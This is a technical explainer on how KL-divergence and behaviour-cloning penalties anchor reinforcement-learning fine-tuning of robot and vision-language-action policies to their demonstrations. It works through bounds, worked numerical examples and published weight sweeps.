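The whole-trajectory formula is still useful as an upper bound. For a policy acting in the real dynamics, the KL divergence between its trajectories and the base policy's is the expected sum of the divergences at each step. Reweighting trajectories therefore solves the same problem with more freedom than any robot has, so the reward it gives is at least as high as any policy can earn at the same KL divergence.

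### Estimating the gain before training

The reweighting formula also gives the improvement in reward exactly. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, prove that the optimal policy's gain over the base policy is

$$\alpha\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi_0) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi^*)\big].$$

In the example where the success rate rises from 20% to 90%, the two divergences are 1.15 and 1.36 nats. Multiplying their sum by 0.28 gives the gain of 0.70.

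Their paper shows how to estimate this gain without training. The method is to run the base policy many times, record the reward from each run, and weight each run by $e^{r/\alpha}$. The estimated gain is the weighted average reward minus the plain average. Repeating the calculation on the same runs with different values of $\alpha$ traces out the best possible tradeoff between reward and KL divergence.

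On a robot, this estimate tends to overstate the gain when chance matters, because it counts lucky episodes as if the policy could choose them. It also requires some successes in the runs. A base policy that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 61% chance of failing all 500 attempts, and the estimated gain is then zero at every weight.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues compared three methods with the limit on two language-model tasks, safety and summarisation. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which generates $N$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to the limit. PPO, the clipped algorithm described earlier, and the related GRPO stayed well below it. The gap may be larger or smaller on robots, but a calculated limit evidently does not predict what training will achieve.

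Best-of-$N$ is cheap in KL terms. Mroueh proves that, under fairly mild conditions, its divergence from the base policy is at most

$$\log N - \frac{N-1}{N},$$

or 1.4 nats for $N = 10$. If the base policy succeeds 20% of the time, the best of ten independent attempts succeeds 89% of the time. A language model can generate ten answers and discard nine, but a robot cannot jam a connector nine times and keep only the tenth attempt. It must choose among motions before making them, as in the selection experiments by Wagenmaker and colleagues, and its results then depend on how accurately the critic rates the options.

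### When is an error locked in?

The success rates above describe a robot that sometimes does the right thing. A fault that all operators share leaves the base policy's actions clustered around the wrong value. Suppose that one dimension of the action is speed, and that the base policy's speeds follow a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu_0$ and spread $\sigma$. The best speed is $a^*$, and the reward falls off on either side of it:

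$$r(a) = -\frac{k}{2}(a-a^*)^2.$$

A larger $k$ means that errors cost more. Applying the reweighting formula produces another Gaussian, with mean

$$\mu = \frac{k\,a^* + (\alpha/\sigma^2)\,\mu_0}{k + \alpha/\sigma^2}.$$

This is a compromise between the best speed and the demonstrators' speed. The fraction of the demonstrators' error that remains is

$$\frac{\mu - a^*}{\mu_0 - a^*} = \frac{\alpha/\sigma^2}{k + \alpha/\sigma^2}.$$

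The same KL weight constrains a narrow base policy much more tightly than a broad one. With $k = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, 91% of the error remains for a narrow policy with $\sigma = 0.1$, and 29% remains for a broad one with $\sigma = 0.5$. Removing 90% of the error requires $\alpha = k\sigma^2/9$, which is 0.0011 for the narrow policy and 0.028 for the broad one.

A mistake is therefore hardest to correct when all the operators make it in the same way. The spread of the demonstrations shows how consistent the operators were, not whether they were right. Engineers often prefer consistent demonstrations because they are easier to clone, but this can make a shared mistake harder to remove later.

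The remaining error also depends on the reward. If $k$ is 0.1 instead of 1, the broad policy at $\alpha = 0.1$ keeps 80% of the error instead of 29%. An inefficiency that barely affects the return is therefore likely to remain after fine-tuning, even where the base policy varies widely.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to faults from the earlier examples, assuming that missed grasps come from variation in the policy's own actions rather than from chance events. The slow robot moves at a speed of 0.5 with a fixed spread of 0.1, and the best speed is 1.

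| Fault in the base policy | Correction | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Misses 20% of grasps | Never miss | 0.22 |
| Picks one of two methods at random | Always use the better one | 0.69 |
| Pauses, with a 1-in-41 chance of moving at each step | Move at once | 3.7 |
| Moves too slowly | Remove 90% of the error | 10.1 at every step |
| Never attempts a recovery | Attempt it when needed | Infinite |

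The pause is a rare-action problem that the robot can fix by changing a single decision, whereas moving faster adds divergence from the demonstrations at every step. This difference is large when the only reward comes at the end. Take an insertion that lasts about 100 steps, with a discount factor of 0.99. If the pause takes up 40 of those steps on average, removing it raises the expected return from 0.39 to 0.55, which is worthwhile when $\alpha$ is below about 0.04. Doubling the speed corrects the whole speed error and raises the return from 0.37 to 0.61. But it adds 12.5 nats of divergence per step, a discounted total of about 490 nats, so it is worthwhile only when $\alpha$ is below about 0.0005.

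The spread σ that determines these penalties is often unreliable. Rudner and colleagues plotted it for a Gaussian neural-network policy cloned from demonstrations of a simulated hand opening a door. The spread was small near the demonstrations and shrank almost to zero away from them, where a sensible policy would be less certain. The KL penalty's pull on the policy's average action grows as $1/\sigma^2$, so the anchor was tightest in states that no demonstrator had visited, where the base policy's average action was also least trustworthy. A robot that has just dropped a connector may be in such a state.

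Actual training does not follow the formula exactly. Luo and colleagues use it to predict which failures a flawed reward will amplify, but they call it a first-order description of training that adjusts the whole network, because such training also creates new behaviour. New behaviour probably arises because the network shares its parameters across states and actions, so an update that makes one motion more likely also changes others. A behaviour with a negligible base probability may therefore appear during training, but the KL penalty for it will still be large.

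### A ceiling for any task

Few tasks fit either of these calculations. A cruder ceiling holds for all of them, provided that the return lies between 0 and 1. It uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. Two policies' expected returns cannot differ by more than the total variation distance between their trajectories. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that distance to $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. Together these give

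$$J(\pi) - J(\pi_0) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi_0)},$$

where the KL divergence covers the whole episode.

With a closeness limit of 0.1 nats, the ceiling on the gain in success rate is 22 percentage points. A base policy that succeeds 20% of the time can nearly reach it, with an exact maximum gain of 19.5 points. For a base policy that succeeds 0.1% of the time, the same limit allows a gain of less than 4 points. Above 2 nats, the ceiling exceeds 100 points and no longer restricts the possible gain.

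Mroueh gives a version for rewards without an upper limit, as long as extreme rewards are at least as rare under the base policy as they would be under a bell curve with variance $v$. The gain is then at most $\sqrt{2v\,\mathrm{KL}}$. No algorithm can exceed this bound, because for a given KL divergence it depends only on how widely the base policy's rewards vary. A base policy that always earns the same reward has $v = 0$ and cannot improve at any finite KL divergence. According to Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the optimal policy does not attain this bound, which is a reason to prefer their exact formula when samples are available.

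The same inequality also limits losses. It still holds if we swap the two policies on the left-hand side only, so a small KL divergence keeps the return from falling far below the base policy's. An anchor tight enough to rule out a large loss this way also rules out an equally large improvement.

Gong, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Regularized Policy Optimization with Imperfect Demonstrations*, apply this reasoning directly to fine-tuning from flawed demonstrations. Their Theorem 4.2 concerns episodes of $H$ steps in which the reward depends only on the state. If $J$ is the average reward per step and $\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the average divergence per step in the states the new policy visits, then

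$$|J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)| \le \max_s |r(s)|\,\sqrt{2H\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

The paper states the theorem for a demonstrator, but notes that in practice the KL penalty uses the cloned policy. The assumption about the reward holds for two of the four simulated tasks: moving a robot arm to a target and controlling the attitude of an aircraft. It nearly holds for the other two, running and hopping, where the reward subtracts a small penalty for large actions.

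The proof has three steps:

1. When rewards depend only on states, the two policies' average rewards can differ only if they visit different states. The difference is at most the largest reward multiplied by the summed difference in how often they visit each state.
2. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by the square root of twice the KL divergence between the visiting frequencies.
3. A lemma from earlier work bounds this divergence by the divergences between the policies' actions. An action at step $t$ can affect all $H - t$ remaining steps, so early differences count for more. Gong and colleagues replace $H - t$ with $H$ throughout, which simplifies the bound and loosens it.

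The factor of $H$ makes the theorem very loose for tasks of realistic length. With 100 steps and a divergence of 0.01 nats per step, the bound is $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$ times the largest reward. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy could improve by that much. For a 250-step episode, the shortest version of the plug task, the bound rules out nothing once the divergence exceeds 0.002 nats per step. For Gaussians of equal spread, that divergence corresponds to shifting the mean in one action dimension by about 6% of the spread.

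The assumption about states is unnecessary. Applying Pinsker's inequality to whole trajectories gives the same bound for rewards between $-R$ and $R$, whether or not they depend on actions, because the divergence between trajectories is $H\,\overline{\mathrm{KL}}$. For rewards between 0 and 1, the bound is half as large, or 0.71 in the 100-step example, which is still too loose to help choose a KL weight.

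The theorem proves that there is a ceiling but doesn't give its value. The true ceiling depends on how the base policy's successes and errors are distributed, which neither $H$ nor the average divergence captures. So Gong and colleagues looked for it experimentally, by training policies on all four tasks with different KL weights.

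## What happens when the KL weight is raised or lowered?

Gong and colleagues chose tasks whose demonstrators had known faults. For HalfCheetah and Hopper, simulated runners with two legs and one leg respectively, the demonstrations came from reinforcement-learning policies whose training was stopped early, at about a third of a fully trained policy's performance. In Reach, a robot arm moves its gripper to a target, and the demonstrations came from a simple feedback controller. It reached 64% of the targets and took 43 steps on average, whereas a well-trained policy usually needs five at most. In attitude control, a fixed-wing aircraft must reach a target speed and direction. A similar controller reached 20% of these targets and took 282 steps on average, whereas a well-trained policy usually needs fewer than 150.

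For each task, the team cloned the demonstrations and then froze the cloned policy while a critic learned to predict its returns. Only then did PPO start to change the policy, with a KL penalty for departing from the clone. The table gives the mean result and its spread over five random seeds, with the measured KL divergence from the clone in brackets. Results are returns, except for attitude control, where they are success rates in percent. (The paper calls the spreads variances, but their size suggests standard deviations.)

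| KL weight | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Reach | Attitude control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone, no practice | 4,967 ± 37 (0) | 1,673 ± 175 (0) | −42.7 ± 1.3 (0) | 16.9 ± 0.4 (0) |
| 1 | 5,709 ± 80 (0.06) | 2,619 ± 209 (0.09) | −41.6 ± 0.7 (0.21) | 16.4 ± 0.4 (0.08) |
| 0.1 | 6,690 ± 597 (1.3) | 2,642 ± 207 (1.6) | −10.4 ± 1.9 (4.7) | 22.5 ± 3.1 (1.9) |
| 0.01 | 7,392 ± 898 (6.8) | 2,047 ± 853 (8.4) | −2.9 ± 0.1 (9.5) | 36.2 ± 1.8 (9.5) |
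| 0.001 | 7,411 ± 836 (28) | 1,626 ± 771 (40) | −3.0 ± 0.2 (42) | 38.3 ± 1.6 (35) |
| 0.0001 | not tested | not tested | not tested | 26.8 ± 6.9 (136) |

Reach is a clear example of a task with a slow demonstrator. The reward is −1 for each step before the arm arrives, so the clone's return of −42.7 means it took about 43 of its 50 permitted steps. With a KL weight of 1, the arm stayed almost as slow as the controller it had copied, but with a weight of 0.01 it needed about three steps.

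On attitude control, a KL weight of 1 kept the policy at the clone's success rate, slightly below the demonstrator's 20%. A weight of 0.1 produced a third more successes than the clone, roughly matching the demonstrator, and 0.001 nearly doubled the demonstrator's success rate. An engineer who stopped at 0.1 would have considered the fine-tuning successful but missed most of the available improvement.

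The same weight had very different effects across tasks because the KL penalty is measured in units of reward, and the tasks have different reward scales. The HalfCheetah clone earns about 5 per step over a 1,000-step episode, whereas no step of Reach can improve by more than 1. At a weight of 1, the penalty for one nat of divergence is therefore a fifth of the HalfCheetah clone's reward per step, but equal to the largest possible gain per step on Reach. Hopper gained 57% at this weight while moving only 0.09 nats from the clone.

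Lowering the KL weight below 0.01 moved the HalfCheetah and Reach policies about four times further from their clones without a measurable gain in return. Hopper did best at 0.1, and almost as well at 1. At 0.001, it lost the improvement it had made at higher weights, and its returns varied much more between the five seeds. Its average return was slightly below the clone's, but the difference is far smaller than the spread between seeds.

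### Why both ends fail

When the KL weight is too high, the penalty for each nat of divergence from the cloned policy exceeds the improvement it allows. The best policy under the objective then stays near the clone, so longer training will not help.

The loose end fails for a different reason. Suppose that $\pi_1$ is the best policy at KL weight $\alpha_1$ and $\pi_2$ is the best at a lower weight $\alpha_2$, with returns $J_1, J_2$ and divergences $K_1, K_2$. Each is the best at its own weight, so

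$$J_1 - \alpha_1 K_1 \ge J_2 - \alpha_1 K_2, \qquad J_2 - \alpha_2 K_2 \ge J_1 - \alpha_2 K_1.$$

Adding the two inequalities gives $K_2 \ge K_1$, and the second then gives $J_2 \ge J_1$. If training always found the best policy, lowering the weight could never lower the return. Hopper's fall from 2,642 to 1,626 is therefore almost certainly a failure of the search. (The argument is only approximate here, because PPO optimised a discounted return. On attitude control it also optimised a graded measure of the flying error instead of the success rate.)

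Gong and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that a looser anchor leaves a larger space to search, so good policies near the clone are harder to find. Their runs without any KL penalty support this. HalfCheetah and Reach improved from the start. Hopper's return dropped and never recovered, while attitude control's dropped and took a long time to recover. Hopper and attitude control are also the two tasks whose results worsen at the bottom of the table. An engineer may therefore be able to learn from one run without a penalty whether a task needs an anchor for stability.

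The drops occurred even though the critic had already learned to predict the clone's returns, so an untrained critic can't fully explain them. A critic that is accurate for the clone may still be wrong about states the policy reaches as it changes.

Gong and colleagues also say that the results agree with their theorem, which limits the improvement possible at a given divergence. The results agree in direction, but they barely test the limit. If the measured divergence is an average per step, the theorem allows the policy trained at weight 1 to gain up to 4.6 in reward per step. The most it could gain is 1, and it gained 0.02.

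Lowering the KL weight did not bring HalfCheetah to the level of a fully trained policy, which would score about three times as much as the demonstrator. At the two lowest weights, it reached only one and a half times the clone's return. Something other than the KL penalty must have limited it at those weights, perhaps PPO itself or the budget of 1.25 million practice steps.

Setting the KL weight to zero doesn't remove the demonstrators' influence, because training still starts from a policy cloned from their demonstrations. On attitude control, a run with zero KL weight raised the success rate from 17% to 26%. A second run, with the same network and no penalty, started from a clone of better demonstrations and went from 37% to 48%. So 20 points of the 22-point difference in final success rates were already there at the start.

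### Why did a higher weight help OpenVLA?

Poyarkov and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they fine-tuned OpenVLA, an open-source VLA, on simulated pick-and-place tasks. Their reference policy was OpenVLA trained on 2,000 demonstrations by a motion-planning program. They tested each policy in scenes like those used for training and in 15 kinds of changed scene, such as those with unfamiliar objects, textures or starting positions. The table gives success rates in percent.

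| Policy | Practice steps | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | none | 82 | 62 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 1 million | 75 | 64 |
| PPO, starting weight 0.1 | 1 million | 68 | 52 |
| PPO, starting weight 0.3 | 1 million | 82 | 63 |
| PPO, starting weight 0.6 | 1 million | 93 | 77 |
| PPO, no KL penalty | 2 million | 92 | 77 |

The KL penalty had a different effect here. Gong and colleagues started practice from the clone, so the divergence was zero at first and the penalty could only limit how far the policy moved from the clone. Poyarkov and colleagues started from a weaker version of OpenVLA, trained on only a small set of demonstrations, and penalised its distance from the stronger reference. At first, the penalty therefore trained the policy to imitate the reference, and lowering the weight reduced this effect.

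The reference was also much better than the aircraft clone, which failed on five of six targets. Staying near a good policy gives up less potential improvement. Gong and colleagues saw this within a single task. When they replaced the aircraft demonstrations with better ones, the best KL weight rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

The OpenVLA experiment is weak evidence about how the KL weight affects the best performance a policy can eventually reach, because the penalty was temporary. It faded to zero by step 300,000, so every run had the same objective for the last 700,000 steps, whatever its starting weight. Differences at one million steps show how much each run had improved by then. At that point, the best anchored policy performed about as well as plain PPO did at two million steps, which suggests that the anchor roughly halved the training needed. Showing that it also raised the best achievable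 performance would require training both versions until neither improved.

Poyarkov and colleagues ran most configurations with two training seeds and some with only one. In *Boosting Vision-Language-Action Finetuning with Feasible Action Neighborhood Prior*, Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained OpenVLA with plain PPO on the same family of tasks for about two million steps, reaching 96% in familiar scenes and 82% in changed ones. The two groups' baselines differ by four or five points, which gives a rough measure of how much such results can vary. The 25-point gap between weights of 0.1 and 0.6 is therefore probably too large to be chance. It is less clear why a weight of 0.1 did worse than no penalty. A weak penalty may do some harm, or that run may have gone badly by chance.

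The largest weight tested worked best, so the optimum could be higher. Even for this task, the experiment doesn't show where a tighter anchor starts to make results worse.

A KL penalty can also speed up learning without preserving any demonstrated behaviour. Niu and colleagues added one that pulls the policy towards a bell curve centred on the action the policy currently makes most likely. They reasoned that moving a gripper 0.9 cm instead of 1 cm usually works just as well, so nearby actions should have similar probabilities. With this penalty, OpenVLA reached 90% success in its training scenes after 98 rounds of practice instead of 249. So faster learning under a KL penalty is weak evidence that the demonstrators' behaviour was worth keeping.

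Some VLAs improve greatly without a KL penalty. In *π_RL*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a VLA from Physical Intelligence using clipped PPO without this penalty. They first trained it on only a few demonstrations per task from LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks, and PPO then raised its average success rate from 58% to 98%. The team froze the vision-language part of the network, about nine-tenths of its parameters, which limited how much the policy could change. The result shows that a KL penalty isn't always necessary for stability, but it doesn't show whether one would have made learning faster or slower.

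### Forward and reverse KL

The two sets of KL weights are not on the same scale, partly because the penalties measure divergence in opposite directions. Gong and colleagues penalise reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, which averages over the new policy's actions, while Poyarkov and colleagues penalise forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\,\|\,\pi)$, which averages over the reference's actions.

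Reverse KL mainly penalises new behaviour, while forward KL mainly penalises abandoning old behaviour. Suppose the base policy attempts a recovery in one of every 1,000 opportunities, and after practice attempts one in half of them. The reverse KL is 2.8 nats, but the forward KL is only 0.7 nats. Suppose instead that the base policy uses two methods equally often, and after practice chooses the better one 99% of the time. The reverse KL is then 0.6 nats and the forward KL is 1.6 nats.

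The direction also changes the ceiling calculated earlier for a single decision, which assumed reverse KL. Under a forward penalty with weight $\alpha$, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\alpha\,\pi_0(y)}{c - r(y)},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. This formula covers the motions that the base policy sometimes makes. The next table compares the best achievable success rates when success earns 1 and failure earns 0.

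| KL weight $\alpha$ | From 20%, reverse | From 20%, forward | From 0.1%, reverse | From 0.1%, forward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 40% | 45% | 0.27% | 3.2% |
| 0.5 | 65% | 65% | 0.73% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 85% | 13% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 92% | 96% | 90% |

At low weights, forward KL preserves more of a common fault than reverse KL does, because its penalty grows without limit as the policy stops doing something the reference policy often does. But it penalizes the policy far less for making rare successes more common. Even if the reference policy never succeeds, the best policy under forward KL succeeds with probability $1-\alpha$ whenever the KL weight $\alpha$ is below 1, while under reverse KL it would never succeed.

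PPO learns only from actions that the current policy tries. The robot therefore won't discover a motion that has negligible probability under that policy, even when the forward KL penalty would allow it.

The two methods also apply the penalty in different places. In Gong and colleagues' written objective, the penalty is part of the reward, so later divergence from the clone also counts against the action that led to it. The policy may then learn to avoid states where it would need to depart from the clone. Poyarkov and colleagues instead add the penalty to the training loss, averaged over the observations in each batch. This changes which actions the policy prefers in those states but doesn't directly discourage it from reaching them.

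Both groups measure divergence in states that the robot reaches during practice. Behaviour cloning minimises, up to a constant, forward KL from the demonstrator in the states the demonstrator visited. If the demonstrator never dropped a connector, a penalty measured only in those states would leave the robot free to learn its own response to dropping one, but would do nothing to stop a bad response. Measuring in the robot's own states helps only if the reference policy behaves sensibly there.

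### When the reference policy's spread collapses

Cloned policies can fail this test badly. In the door-opening example from Rudner and colleagues, the clone's spread shrank almost to zero away from the demonstrations. For a Gaussian policy with average action $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$, the BC loss for a demonstrated action $a$ is, apart from a constant,

$$\log\sigma + \frac{(a-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

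The more closely the network fits the demonstrated actions, the smaller the spread that minimises this loss. A flexible network can fit them almost exactly and so learn to output tiny spreads. The loss is computed only on states in the demonstrations, so training doesn't teach the network to output larger spreads in other states.

The effect on a reverse KL penalty follows from the formula for two Gaussians with different spreads:

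$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \log\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose the new policy has a spread of 0.1 and the same average action as the reference. The divergence is zero if the reference's spread is also 0.1, 47 nats if it is 0.01, and about 5,000 nats if it is 0.001. At a KL weight of 0.1, the penalty in the last two cases is 4.7 and 500 units of reward at a single step. If the task reward is at most 1, the penalty outweighs it, even though the two policies have the same average action.

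The new policy can reduce this penalty by narrowing its action distribution, but then it stops exploring. It can also avoid states where the penalty is large, but these include states where it might learn to recover from mistakes. If it does enter them, a few very large penalties can dominate an update. These problems explain the slow, unstable and suboptimal learning that Rudner and colleagues reported for several common kinds of reference policy.

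The proposed remedy was a non-parametric reference policy, which computes its predictions directly from the stored demonstrations. One example is a Gaussian process, whose spread grows as the robot moves away from the recorded states. If the reference's spread in an unfamiliar state is 0.5 instead of 0.01, moving the average action by 0.1 gives a divergence of 1.1 nats instead of 97. The anchor is therefore looser far from the demonstrated states. With such references, KL-anchored training significantly outperformed the leading methods of the time on simulated locomotion and dexterous-hand tasks.

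Forward KL is much less sensitive to this problem. In the example with equal average actions, shrinking the reference's spread from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the forward KL only from 1.8 to 4.1 nats. The pull on the new policy's average action depends on the new policy's own spread instead of the reference's. But forward KL still pushes the new policy to become as narrow as the reference.

Narrow distributions also occur in current VLAs. Niu and colleagues found that OpenVLA concentrated its probability on very few actions after supervised training on a small dataset. PPO then broadened the distribution as the success rate rose. A KL penalty that kept the policy close to its supervised version would have opposed this broadening.

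The paper's own penalty is a useful test because the spread of its target can be set directly. It uses reverse KL, but its target is centred on the policy's preferred action instead of the demonstrator's. With the KL weight fixed at 1, target spreads from 0.1 to 2.0 gave similar results, a spread of 0.05 reduced performance, and 0.01 made training collapse. Training also became unstable when the weight was raised to 2, and failed completely at 5 and 10.

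Too little randomness can make training unstable even without a KL penalty. Chen and colleagues varied the noise they added to their VLA's actions during practice on one group of LIBERO tasks. After 100 training rounds, the success rate had risen from 65% to 98% with a noise level of 0.8, but only to 73% with 0.2. They attribute the instability at low noise to much larger gradients, which determine how far each update changes the network. If training fails under a KL penalty, the engineer should therefore check the spreads of both policies before concluding that the KL weight is the cause.

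## What happens when the behaviour-cloning weight is raised or lowered?

For a policy with a fixed spread, the behaviour-cloning (BC) loss is a squared distance between actions, so a narrow base policy doesn't inflate it the way it inflates a reverse KL penalty. Researchers use the name "BC loss" for two different anchors. An imitation loss compares the policy's actions with the demonstrators' actions, but only in the states recorded in the demonstrations. A proposal penalty compares the policy's action with the one the base policy proposes, in any state the robot reaches.

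### Where each loss opposes improvement

Suppose that the policy outputs a single action $\mu(s)$ and that a critic estimates its return as $Q(s,\mu(s))$. With an imitation loss and BC weight $w$, training minimises

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[Q(s,\mu(s))\big] + w\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\|\mu(s)-a\|^2\big],$$

where $\mathcal{B}$ is the stored record of practice and $\mathcal{D}$ the demonstrations. With a proposal penalty, it minimises

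$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{B}}\big[-Q(s,\mu(s)) + w\,\|\mu(s)-a_{\text{base}}(s)\|^2\big].$$

Setting the gradient to zero in a single state shows where the action settles:

$$\mu_{\text{imitation}} = \bar a + \frac{b}{d}\cdot\frac{\nabla_a Q}{2w}, \qquad \mu_{\text{proposal}} = a_{\text{base}} + \frac{\nabla_a Q}{2w}.$$

Here $\nabla_a Q$ is the slope of the critic's estimate as the action changes, and $\bar a$ is the average demonstrated action in that state. The fractions of practice and of demonstration time spent in the state are $b$ and $d$. (The formulas treat each state separately, whereas a real network shares its parameters across states.)

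The ratio $b/d$ makes the two losses behave differently. If the robot spends 2% of its practice fumbling at the port and the operators spent 0.2% of their time there, the imitation loss allows an edit ten times as large as the proposal penalty does. In a state that no demonstrator visited, $d$ is zero and the imitation loss has no direct effect. The imitation loss therefore hinders improvement mainly along the demonstrated path, where the recordings contain the operators' slowness, and leaves the robot free to learn recoveries. The proposal penalty also hinders new recoveries, and in unfamiliar states it may pull the robot towards a poor proposal.

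In the earlier speed example, where the reward falls off with curvature $k$ around the best speed, a proposal penalty with weight $w$ leaves a fraction $2w/(k+2w)$ of the demonstrators' error. With $k = 1$, that is 17% at a weight of 0.1 and 67% at a weight of 1. The fraction doesn't depend on the base policy's spread, so a fault that all operators share is no harder to correct than an equally large fault on which they vary.

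The base policy may propose several different actions for one state, such as steering left or right around the obstacle in the earlier example. Penalising the distance from random proposals then pulls the policy being trained towards the middle. *Flow Q-Learning* (Park, Li and Levine, 2025) avoids this by giving two networks the same random noise. One, a flow policy, turns the noise into an action through a series of small steps and learns only by cloning. The other turns it into an action in one step, and learns to raise the critic's estimate while staying close to the flow policy's output. When the noise leads the flow policy to steer left, the penalty pulls the one-step policy left too.

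Park and colleagues also prove that this penalty is at least as large as the squared Wasserstein distance between the two policies, which measures how far probability must move in action space to turn one policy's distribution into the other's. KL divergence does not account for this distance. Under a squared-distance penalty, an action that the base policy never takes incurs only a small penalty if it is close to one that the base policy does take.

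### Why the weight means nothing without the scale of the values

Multiplying all rewards by ten makes the slope $\nabla_a Q$ ten times as large, so the same BC weight allows an edit up to ten times as large. A weight copied from one task to another is therefore uninformative unless the two critics produce values of similar size.

Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with this in an algorithm called TD3+BC. It learns from a fixed dataset without any practice, by maximising

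$$\lambda\,Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2$$

over the stored states and actions. The multiplier $\lambda$ is on the value instead of the imitation loss, so a larger $\lambda$ means a looser anchor. As *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) describes, TD3+BC divides the values by their mean absolute size in each training batch. *Fast and Highly Expressive Policy Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same rule for a flow policy:

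$$\lambda = \frac{\eta}{\mathbb{E}\big[|Q(s,a)|\big]}.$$

The engineer now sets $\eta$, which has no reward units. Multiplying every reward by ten leaves the balance unchanged.

Normalising removes the units, but it doesn't guarantee that the anchor stays equally tight throughout training. In the plug example, with a discount factor of 0.99, a motion that saves ten steps of a 100-step insertion raises the return by 0.039. Once the robot has cut the insertion to 50 steps, saving another ten raises the return by 0.064, which is 1.65 times as much. With a fixed weight and no normalisation, the anchor has therefore loosened. Here normalisation cancels the change exactly, because the value has also grown by a factor of 1.65, from 0.37 to 0.61.

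Suppose instead that the robot receives a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds. The values are then negative. As the robot gets faster, their magnitude falls from 63 to 40 while the benefit of saving ten steps grows from 3.9 to 6.4, so the normalised anchor loosens by a factor of 2.7. The anchor can also tighten if the robot becomes so reliable that every action leads to success, because all the values rise while the differences between actions shrink.

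At the start of practice, an untrained critic usually outputs values near zero, so a fixed weight keeps the policy close to its anchor until the critic has learned something. Dividing by the mean absolute value removes this protection because it scales the critic's meaningless early outputs up to the normal size.

Published weights show how much the scale matters. Park and colleagues didn't normalise the values in their experiments, and they searched weights from 1,000 to 30,000 on tasks with a simulated dexterous hand, where returns are much larger, and from 3 to 1,000 on their other tasks. For new tasks they recommend normalising and starting with weights between 0.03 and 10, a much narrower range. *SAC Flow* (2025) uses weights of 100 to 300 on tasks with cubes, but 10,000 on a lifting task for the stored data and 1,000 once practice begins.

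### What recent sweeps found

Differences in scale don't explain all of the variation. Park and colleagues varied the weight on three tasks and say it needs tuning for each because the data differs in how suboptimal it is. *One-Step Generative Policies with Q-Learning* (2025), which used a coarse search and then a finer one on each task, also reports that the best weight varied greatly between tasks. Both sweeps measured learning from stored data, without practice to correct the critic, so they are better evidence that the weight matters than of which weight is best during practice.

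A robot may need less anchoring once it starts to practise. In *Adversarial Fine-tuning in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control* (2025), simulated walking and running robots first learned with TD3+BC and then practised while an adversary disturbed them. Keeping the behaviour-cloning term during practice slowed improvement and slightly lowered final performance. The disturbances made the original data a poor guide, so this case favours a loose anchor.

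*Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron et al., 2026) shows that the effect of a BC weight also depends on which data the loss imitates. The researchers trained policies on stored data for simulated tasks, then discarded the data and let the robots practise for a million steps. During this practice, the BC loss trained the base policy to imitate the robot's own recent actions. In two algorithms, performance collapsed at every BC weight they tried, from a tenth to ten times the default, and only turning the BC loss off prevented the collapse.

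A base policy trained this way loses what it learned from the demonstrations. Its error on held-out demonstrated actions rose sharply within the first 100,000 steps, and its actions became less varied, so the critic had a narrower range of experience to learn from. Freezing the base policy avoided this. The same contrast appeared with robomimic recordings from six human operators. Seeding the practice data with 25,000 steps from the pretrained policy prevented the complete collapse, but freezing still gave better results.

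The sweep reveals less about the effect of the weight's size than it seems to. In one of the two algorithms, the base policy proposes actions and a critic selects among them, so the base policy trains on the cloning loss alone. Multiplying that loss by ten doesn't change which policy minimises it. The optimiser, Adam, also largely cancels the multiplication because it rescales gradients by their recent size. In that algorithm, a weight of 0.1 therefore probably didn't anchor the policy to the demonstrations any more loosely.

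The other algorithm was flow Q-learning, which also has a proposal penalty between the one-step policy and the flow policy. When Islam and colleagues removed that penalty and kept the flow policy frozen, the success rate fell to zero. Setting "the BC weight" to zero can therefore rescue training or make it fail, depending on which loss the weight multiplies.

Critic errors probably contribute to the collapse without a proposal penalty. *Reinforcement Learning via Fixed-point Flow Matching* (2026) points out that a critic trained on stored data is reliable only near that data and systematically overestimates values elsewhere, by large amounts. A policy with no anchor moves towards the actions whose values the critic most overestimates. Practice can correct these errors, but only after the robot has tried the bad actions, and a robot that stops succeeding may collect too little useful experience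 to recover.

### RL Token

The plug robot from the first section is the clearest real-world test of a proposal penalty. Xu and colleagues trained it with a method called RL Token, named after a compact summary of the VLA's internal features. A small transformer learns to compress those features into one vector, from which a decoder must be able to reconstruct them. The actor, the small network that edits the frozen VLA's motions, receives this vector, the robot's own position and the proposed chunk of actions. Xu and colleagues train it to minimise

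$$-Q(s,a) + w\,\|a-\tilde a\|^2,$$

where $a$ is the edited chunk and $\tilde a$ the proposed one. Because the actor receives the particular proposal as an input, the penalty doesn't pull it towards an average of different proposals.

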